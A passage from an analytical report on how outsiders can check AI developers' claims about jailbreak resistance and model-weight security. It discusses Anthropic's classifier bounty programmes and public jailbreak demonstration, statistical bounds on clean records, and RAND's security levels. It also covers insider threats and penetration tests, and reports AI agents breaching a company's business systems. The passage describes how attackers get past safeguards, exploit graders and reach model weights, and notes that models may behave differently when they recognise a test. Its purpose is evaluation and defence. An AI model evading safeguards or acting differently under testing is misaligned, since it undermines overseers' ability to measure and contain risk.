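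The researchers reasoned that a non-expert attacker, who cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every question. They therefore looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. A trained chemist who lacks one piece of information needs much less help. Participants did extract some harmful information, so a result that counts as a pass against novices might count as a failure against chemists.

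The time needed to break a safeguard can also depend on the type of misuse tested. Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful categories. A developer that claims to prevent "misuse" is therefore claiming much more than one that mentions only biological weapons.

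The pass mark in the bounty programme was half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points. The same reports give quite different results under other pass marks.

| Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|
| One report answers all ten questions in at least half the detail | None of 113 reports |
| One report answers more than six questions in at least half the detail | Nine reports |
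| One report answers questions in full detail | Five questions at most |
| One person's reports, taken together, answer questions in full detail | Six questions at most |

Anthropic's result that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the pass mark in the first row. The definition requires answers to only the "vast majority" of questions, so a stricter judge could have argued that a report answering eight or nine of the ten qualified. A developer could also improve its result a good deal by choosing harder questions, since only four reports answered the hardest of the ten, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

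Grading can overstate or understate how much an answer would help an attacker. Sharma and colleagues believe that the most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the grader had trouble distinguishing common knowledge from information that someone could act on, so it may have missed some useful answers.

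A detailed answer may also be wrong. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of jailbreak on a model answering GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other, so some attackers who get past the safeguards are left with a much less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

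Outsiders also need to know how the model performs without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that policymakers need evaluation results both with and without safeguards. If a developer publishes only the result with safeguards on, a reader can't tell whether the safeguards blocked a dangerous answer or the model was unable to give one.

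The skill of the attackers depends on how they are recruited. Anthropic received 800 applications for the bounty programme and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom it counted as active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. An outsider should also ask whether the testers had any stake in the result.

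The participants had about two months and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000." The participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could submit a second time after learning which answers had passed. A real attacker would get less help but could continue for longer than two months.

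Developers can also make a test easier to pass by making the safeguards stricter, and a system that refused every request would pass any test of misuse. The version in the bounty programme refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic later built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the bounty participants had not attacked that version. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless or low-risk requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution, and says it widened this margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A red-team result therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the refusal rate and keeps the same settings after release.

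### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers make n attempts, each with the same chance p of getting past the safeguards, and no attempt affects another. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious reader can ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound.

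After 3,000 attempts without a success, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 0.1 percent. At that rate, a million similar attempts by the public would produce about 1,000 successes. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success.

The answer also depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Anthropic counted participants as active only if they made at least 15 requests, so the 183 active participants made at least 2,745 requests. The bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is about 0.1 percent if each request is an attempt, but 1.6 percent if each person is, or 16 in every thousand people of similar skill and persistence. Counting people is safer because one person's requests are usually variations on the same few ideas.

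Some attempts do not test the safeguards because they would fail without them. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against a model with no safety training, and only about 16 percent succeeded. They think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get around the safeguards. If the same share applied to 3,000 attempts that all failed, only 480 would be informative, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 0.1 to about 0.6 percent.

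The formula's biggest weakness is that it assumes attempts are independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, so someone's five-hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. They also share methods that work, and anyone who copies one will probably succeed until the developer fixes the flaw. The safeguards might therefore hold for months and then fail thousands of times in a week, which an average rate would hide. A test that ends before anyone finds the first working method also cannot show how many people would use it afterwards.

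### The public demonstration

After the bounty programme, Anthropic ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, inviting people to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post updated after the event, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some of the others. The remaining two did not meet the contest's definition. The safeguards failed once, twice or four times, depending on how strictly one reads "universal," and Anthropic, their developer, made that judgment.

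This result does not contradict the bounty programme, in which no one succeeded. One success among 339 people is about 0.3 percent, well below the 1.6 percent that the bounty programme could not rule out. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and rules. Also, 339 is the number of people who passed the first question, so the count may leave out those who failed it.

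The timing of the four full clearances illustrates why independence fails. All four came in the last two days of the seven-day test, so a five-day test would have recorded no full clearances. If a full clearance had been equally likely on each day, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would have been under 1 percent. Participants had to work through the questions and had time to improve their methods, and on the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

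Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration helped attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic estimated that improved grading would have changed the outcome of only 0.26 percent of submissions.

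### Newer results from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in further bounty programmes, each with eight target questions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack counted as universal only if it drew answers to all eight.

| Design | Requests by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million requests | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
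|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence, a cheap one first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final design, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The first row changes how to read the 2025 bounty result. Testers who attacked a newer version of the same basic design found four universal jailbreaks and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The version in the original programme was much stricter, so its clean record was not evidence about later versions.

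Bounty participants made 569,000 requests to the third design without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A reader who saw only the bounty figures would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about what a skilled attacker could do, however many requests the participants had made.

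The final design underwent an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as substantially more robust than the original system, with "no universal jailbreak yet discovered." It refused only 0.05 percent of production traffic in a month-long trial, so Anthropic did not get this result by refusing a large share of ordinary requests.

The counts alone are fairly weak evidence of an improvement over the earlier design, because a count of one vulnerability is so small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result this favourable to the final design about 15 percent of the time, even generously assuming that every request was independent. Other evidence also suggests an improvement. On a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that combining an external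 classifier with a check on the model's internal activity stopped more attacks than either did alone. That comparison is easier to repeat than a bounty programme, but it covers only attacks that people had already thought of.

Government testers have measured the effort needed to break safeguards instead of counting breaches. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies said it rose from roughly ten minutes to seven hours. This measure doesn't treat attempts as independent, and it is useful even when the safeguards eventually fail. It still depends on who the experts are, because a less skilled attacker might need weeks and one with a new automated tool might need minutes.

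In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because of a test that Anthropic did not control. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide code to exploit one, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The order barred foreign nationals from using the two models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. It restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls.

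Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases." This figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how often new techniques would fail. Even with the known technique, if 1 percent of attempts got through and each was independent, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic might notice and ban such a person, and it says that whatever gets through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Outsiders would need separate evidence for each point.

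US government researchers also tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong." Without the test report, readers cannot tell how long the researchers tried to break the safeguards or what they counted as a failure. Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks, including a standard definition of "universal jailbreak." An agreed definition would make it much easier to compare different developers' results.

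### From test results to an estimate of risk

Outsiders can know that an expert needed seven hours to get past a system's safeguards and still not know how much harm those safeguards prevent. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes to close this gap with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, wrote one for a hypothetical developer.

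The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, T, through one class of risk. The claim has three supporting parts:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- Risk along that route stays below T while the safeguards work and the developer follows its own procedures.
- The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

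A "novice" here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so this attacker is somewhat poorer than the one Karnofsky imagined.

Most of the work supports the second part. Specialists first write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each red-teamer fulfils over time. Banning their accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when an account would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team tries to get around bans and identity checks to find out how long the penalty should be. The developer combines the results into a curve that shows how much the safeguards delay an attacker.

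The next step is an "uplift model," a calculation of how much the assistant raises the risk above what it would be if nobody had the assistant. For each situation the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Specialists estimate a, D and f(t). They also estimate p(t) for attackers with no assistant and for attackers with an unguarded one, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities in the second case.

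The red-team results enter through one more equation. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests a day and needs r requests to reach a certain chance of success, which takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r) days, the novice reaches the same chance only after r/Q + E(r) days:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that each needs 200 requests at ten a day, or 20 days. If 60 of them would persist that long and each would then have a 10 percent chance of success, an unguarded assistant would lead to six successes a year. If the safeguards add 60 days and only five people would persist for 80, the expected number falls to 0.5. The developer then subtracts the successes it would expect with no assistant. If specialists had misjudged people's patience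 and 20 would persist for 80 days, the expected number before subtraction would be two, even though the red-team results would be the same.

Clymer and colleagues model attempts as independent. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious. They rely on continued testing after release to deal with shared jailbreaks. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, searches the internet for new methods and may buy them on black markets. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

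Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, but they show how a developer could check whether it is short enough. In a simulation with example figures, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Risk still takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to carry out their plans. A response within one month therefore comes soon enough. This argument fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and they leave those cases to future work.

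### Which premises an outsider can test

A safety case helps outsiders find the weak points in a developer's reasoning. They can check some premises by inspection or by repeating a test, but others depend on estimates that nobody can check directly.

| Premise | What an outsider with access could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers need | Whether independent specialists would choose similar requests | Whether anyone has missed a route to harm |
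| The tested safeguards match those in use | Versions, settings and refusal rates | Whether any remaining differences matter |
| The red team is better than a typical novice | Credentials, pay, hours, and whether a second team gets the same result | How the team compares with attackers nobody has met |
| Bans slow attackers down | How long it takes to open a new account after a ban | How much time illegal methods would save |
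| The developer responds within a month | Dates of past reports and fixes | Whether it could fix an entirely new kind of attack |
| Few people would persist for long enough | Very little | The number of attackers and their patience |

Clymer and colleagues cite "expert assessment" as evidence for at least five of their claims, including the claim that the uplift model is cautious. Engineers in other fields also rely on expert judgement, so this is not necessarily a weakness. But an outsider who disagrees with the experts can't settle the disagreement by attacking the model again. The case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, which is hard to confirm if models can recognise a test.

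Even a developer's own specialists can struggle with these estimates. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in this position can measure how much its safeguards slow people down much better than it can measure the harm this prevents.

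Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is simple and its inputs very uncertain, but argue that it is generally still better than no model. Its main advantage for an outsider is that the inputs are visible. A regulator could keep the developer's red-team results, replace its estimate of attackers' patience with a more pessimistic one, and check whether the claim still holds. If a small change reverses the conclusion, the red-team results leave it largely uncertain whether the claim is true.

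### What a robustness goal did inside Anthropic

Outcome goals may be worth having even when outsiders cannot fully verify them, if they make companies work harder. Karnofsky's post offers some evidence for this. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, which then set a goal of making models highly resistant to jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses. He believes the company would not have achieved the robustness it did without a very similar policy.

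In his account, researchers gave priority to the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve users, keep them cheap and fast, and update those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Staff had to handle customers' complaints about false alarms, decide which customers should get exemptions, and make sure that partner companies offering Anthropic's models ran the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, and a senior official responsible for the policy met regularly with the departments to coordinate them.

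This supports outcome goals, because the first working version could have satisfied a requirement to "run a classifier", whereas a goal of robustness gave Anthropic a reason to look for weaknesses in that version and replace it. Cunningham and colleagues did both within about a year of the first paper. The goal also drew attention to exemptions and partner platforms, which a bounty programme on a single product would not test.

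However, the evidence comes from one insider, Karnofsky, who had an interest in the result because he advised on carrying out the policy and later led its rewrite. Sharma and colleagues confirm that they did their work under the policy's commitments, but nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without those commitments. Some of the effect may also have come from having a clear public commitment and a senior official in charge of it, and a company could have both while also following a list of named safeguards. Karnofsky is unsure whether robustness against these particular uses was worth all the effort Anthropic put into it.

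## How outsiders check a claim that model weights are secure

Karnofsky's example commitment also allowed a developer to store a dangerous model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. This is an outcome standard too, but it is harder to test than resistance to misuse. A developer can pay hundreds of people to attack a chatbot and count the harmful outputs they get, but very few people can attempt to steal weights, and anyone who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet.

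Developers and researchers state the security goal as an outcome, usually that a named class of attacker should fail to steal the weights. They then judge whether a developer has met that goal by checking a list of security measures, as a substitute for testing the outcome directly.

### Why a clean record proves little

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Nobody can estimate the chance of another theft from so few cases, and there may have been others. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

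A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A company that knows of no theft may have excellent security or poor monitoring. Better monitoring could even make a company's record look worse, because the company would find intrusions that a careless competitor would miss.

Theft also depends on the weakest link. Suppose an attacker can try ten separate routes to the weights. Nine of them each offer a 1 percent chance of success, and the tenth, a forgotten backup copy, offers 50 percent. The chance that at least one works is

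1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.5) ≈ 54 percent

Halving the risk on all nine well-defended routes lowers the total only to about 52 percent, while halving the risk from the forgotten copy lowers it to about 31 percent. An auditor who inspected only the nine well-defended routes would have learned almost nothing about whether the weights were safe.

The weak point can be far from the asset. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. The breach began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

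### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system at each level should stop. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, encryption of weights where practical |
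| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, staged attempts to steal the weights, four independent layers |
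| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

These levels make an outcome claim more precise. A developer can replace the vague claim "our weights are secure" with "a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal our weights", which at least names the attacker. The levels also make gaps visible. For example, Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

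The requirement for independent layers shows how an item on the list can depend on judgement. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, an attacker would get through two layers one time in 100 and eight layers one time in 100 million. But if one administrator can switch off several layers, a criminal can defeat them all by bribing that administrator. An auditor can easily count the layers, but to establish that they are independent, the auditor has to think of everything that could defeat more than one of them.

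### How a list came to stand for a result

To build the lists, RAND's researchers first sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. They then collected 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for evidence that someone had used each one successfully.

Next, they asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method. The researchers generally put measures against a method into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. They then revised the lists with the experts to account for how measures interact.

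The method does not include building the system on the list and attacking it. The ratings also assume a target protected about as well as an average technology company, plus whichever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. They are therefore evidence about which attacks a developer needs to defend against, but much weaker evidence that the full set of recommended defences would succeed. Readers have to rely on the experts' judgement for that.

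The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and differed on details at level 3. At the top two levels, they disagreed more fundamentally about what security requires. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that a developer must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to a few dozen or fewer, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which ones contributed most to security. This makes it hard for a checker who finds one measure missing to judge how much it matters.

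RAND acknowledged these limits. It called the lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected security teams to adapt them. A developer may lack a listed measure but have achieved the same protection another way, or may have every measure and still have an extra copy of the weights on a badly protected machine.

An outsider can therefore use the lists more confidently to reject a claim than to accept it. If a developer says it can withstand crime syndicates but lets engineers keep weights on their laptops, the claim is hard to believe. A complete set of level 3 measures makes the same claim more plausible, but the outsider still doesn't know how well the measures work or whether they cover every copy of the weights.

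Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, nevertheless called this work very influential on companies' policies. Painter, then policy director at METR, had advised many companies on these policies and found that they seldom asked why they should adopt particular security measures, because they had plenty of security expertise and mainly wanted to know what other companies had committed to. A list of measures can thus become an industry norm without anyone testing whether it produces the promised result.

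Painter also pointed out that some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that putting such measures in place might mean stopping the whole team's other work.

### Whether the highest level is achievable

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 [level 5] is currently not possible." It did not think off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice were enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from the national security community. RAND also defines level 5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

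A more detailed plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was first issued in March and updated in June. It sets out 43 controls in ten families, building on a catalogue that the American government already uses, and aims for protection against nation-states by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national effort to reach the same goal.

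A checker will be able to find out whether a data centre has the 43 controls, but it will still be debatable whether the centre would withstand the best-resourced intelligence agencies, because no ordinary testing firm can imitate such an agency.

In his February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would have capabilities for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to provide that protection so quickly without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

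### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's policy sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It first applied the stronger ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The deployment part of ASL-3 covered misuse and relied on the Constitutional Classifiers. The security part required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

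The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It did not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The policy excluded them because further testing should confirm that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous.

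To show that it had reached this outcome, Anthropic had to meet criteria on threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and its partners' environments. It published a table matching each criterion to the measures it had taken. The table shows what Anthropic did for each criterion, but readers have to trust that the measures together would defeat most attackers.

Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls. It described four of the main ones:

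- Two-party control: anyone who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires after a limited time.
- Egress bandwidth controls: limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.
- Endpoint software control: company devices run only approved programs.
- Change management: some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically.

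Egress controls that limit how fast data can leave a network slow the theft of model weights, which can reach terabytes for a frontier model. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy one terabyte in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, it would take more than eleven days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. An auditor can read the limit in the configuration and do this calculation, but also needs to know how quickly staff respond to an alarm and whether data can leave by a route without a limit.

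Anthropic called these controls "preliminary" and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. In May 2025, an inspector could therefore have confirmed that the measure existed, even though Anthropic did not think it yet produced the intended result. Some of RAND's experts had thought limits on output rates extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

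The share of employees working on security was one of the easiest items to check, but it had the loosest connection to theft and was little help in judging a criminal's chances of getting the weights. The standard anticipated a share of 5 to 10 percent, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent. That figure included people in "security-adjacent" roles, so a stricter count might have fallen below the range.

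Anthropic disclosed some weaknesses. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some of the measures did not yet apply everywhere. It also said that outside audits of an early design had led to important suggestions for improvement, but it did not list the suggestions.

### Which insiders the standard covered

Anthropic changed the scope of the standard just before the activation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. According to its change log, Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor.

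Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. The standard therefore covered theft by a sales employee but not by an engineer who works with the weights, although the engineer could presumably steal them much more easily.

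Anthropic still had measures that restrain a dishonest engineer, including two-party control, and it promised further work on sophisticated insider threats when it announced the activation. But it no longer had to show that its measures could stop such an engineer.

The exclusion also complicates the claim about outside attackers. Criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, and one who controls an engineer's laptop can do much of what the engineer can. RAND points out that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from outsiders who impersonate them or break into their devices. If Anthropic could not stop a determined engineer, it would need another reason to believe it could stop a criminal using the engineer's account.

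Critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the wording because it could not meet the earlier version. The company may instead have been clarifying what it had always intended, or have decided that theft by these insiders contributed little to the risks in question. Outsiders could compare the two texts but could not check either against the company's actual security. They also could not judge the size of the exclusion without knowing how many employees could request access.

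### Two readings inside the company

Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the standard required. By Karnofsky's account, some believed the company was aiming to prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic probably met this weaker requirement even without measures such as the egress controls, so it was achievable but not very ambitious.

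The May 2025 wording supports the lower reading because it explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders. But the confusion shows that such a standard can be hard to check from outside. If people with access to both the company's systems and the policy's writers understood the target differently, an auditor could report that Anthropic had met the standard without readers knowing which target the auditor meant.

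Anthropic's announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that implementing ASL-3 overall "did prove feasible." This is compatible with Karnofsky's account if the company means the lower reading. According to GovAI, the research centre that analysed the new policy, Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

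Karnofsky credited the standard with prompting a concerted effort on security at Anthropic and with helping the company expand its security capacity faster. But the effort centred on a handful of measures, above all the egress controls. He considered those a pretty good bet, but worried that the focus had led Anthropic to underinvest in "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that would help against a wide range of threats.

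He also doubted that protecting weights was the best priority, although he had once encouraged it. Some valuable secrets are much smaller than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of the ideas behind AI models, points out that some of these secrets can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A limit on outgoing data would not prevent such leaks.

This is one insider's impression, and Karnofsky did not publish budgets or staff hours that would let others check it. If he is right, the list of measures influenced which work got done as well as how people judged the outcome. Some of the neglected work may also have mattered to that outcome.

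### What penetration tests add

In a penetration test, a company authorises skilled people to attack its systems. Auditors usually examine controls one at a time, but an attacker can combine small weaknesses in several of them, and a test can reveal whether that works. If the testers reach the weights, they disprove the claim that people of their ability would fail, and an inspection rarely gives such a conclusive result.

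RAND's lists call for more demanding tests at higher security levels. Level 3 includes testing by a well-funded, elite outside team that has access to the system's design and code and also tests what an insider could do. At level 4, testers try to steal the weights by hand and with automated tools, and the developer brings in people with experience of intelligence agencies. These entries set no pass mark, so a developer could satisfy all of them even in a year when every team defeated its security.

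Anthropic said that penetration testers and red teams regularly simulate attacks on the company, and that outsiders can report flaws through a bounty programme. It did not publish the results alongside its list of controls, so readers know only that testing takes place.

Failed attacks are also weaker evidence here than in tests of misuse, because there are far fewer of them. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programmes made hundreds of thousands of requests, while a company might commission a few serious penetration tests a year. Suppose eight equally able teams try to reach the weights and all fail. Solving (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, as earlier for jailbreaks, gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 31 percent for p, the chance that another team of the same ability would succeed.

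Real thieves may also be better equipped or less scrupulous than the testers. A testing firm is unlikely to have the secret software flaws that an intelligence agency collects, and its contract usually puts some systems off limits and sets an end date. The firm also will not blackmail an engineer or threaten the engineer's family, though RAND includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates among the attack methods it lists. RAND's level 4 list includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, but staff who turn down a staged bribe might still give in to a real threat.

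Developers can learn more from a small number of tests by letting testers start inside the company's systems, for example with an ordinary employee's account. If the testers still cannot reach the weights, that is considerably better evidence than a month of failing to get past the login page, which reveals nothing about the defences behind it. Testers could also try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights, to see whether controls on outgoing data stop it and how soon anyone reacts. An outsider who reads that a company "passed" a penetration test should therefore ask where the testers started, what was off limits, how long they had, and whether they tried to copy anything.

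### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral attacked Anthropic without this kind of agreement on scope. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes Cathedral's claim that its AI agents entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages.

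Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bounty programme's rules, while Cathedral maintained that it had followed research standards. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary of news coverage, Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed off the access the same day. Outsiders would need the logs to find out how much the monitoring missed.

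The intrusion tested an outcome directly and showed that a small outside group could get into the business systems. It showed much less about the security of the weights. Anthropic may have separated them well from the systems that Cathedral entered, but the fact that the intrusion didn't reach them is evidence of good protection only if the agents tried to reach them and failed. The intrusion did not breach the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns theft of weights. It could still have made such a theft easier, because someone who has read salary details and internal messages knows more about which employees to bribe and how to impersonate their colleagues.

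Earlier in the year, CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access, through a vendor's environment, to Mythos, a model it had given to a small group of companies. Someone who gets in this way can use a model without possessing its weights, so a checker who examined only how Anthropic stores weights would miss the problem.

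Both cases are consistent with Karnofsky's worry about routine security, but neither proves that attention to weights caused the gaps. Large companies depend on many suppliers, and RAND lists attacks through suppliers as a separate category.

Cathedral's use of AI agents points to another problem with matching lists of measures to classes of attacker, because AI may change what each class can do. RAND's experts rated what each class could do in 2024 and judged eight of the 38 methods feasible for states but beyond criminals and insiders. Nevo has since warned that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If criminals can now use some of those eight methods, a developer could have every measure on the level 3 list and no longer be protected against the attackers that level is meant to stop. To find out, a checker would have to repeat both the ratings and the inspection.

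## Box-ticking and test-gaming

Checks can change how a company behaves. A developer that expects an auditor to count its security controls has a reason to install ones that are easy to count, and if it can guess what a red team will ask, it has a reason to prepare for those questions first. Economists have studied this problem most closely in the design of pay.

### Why measured work crowds out the rest

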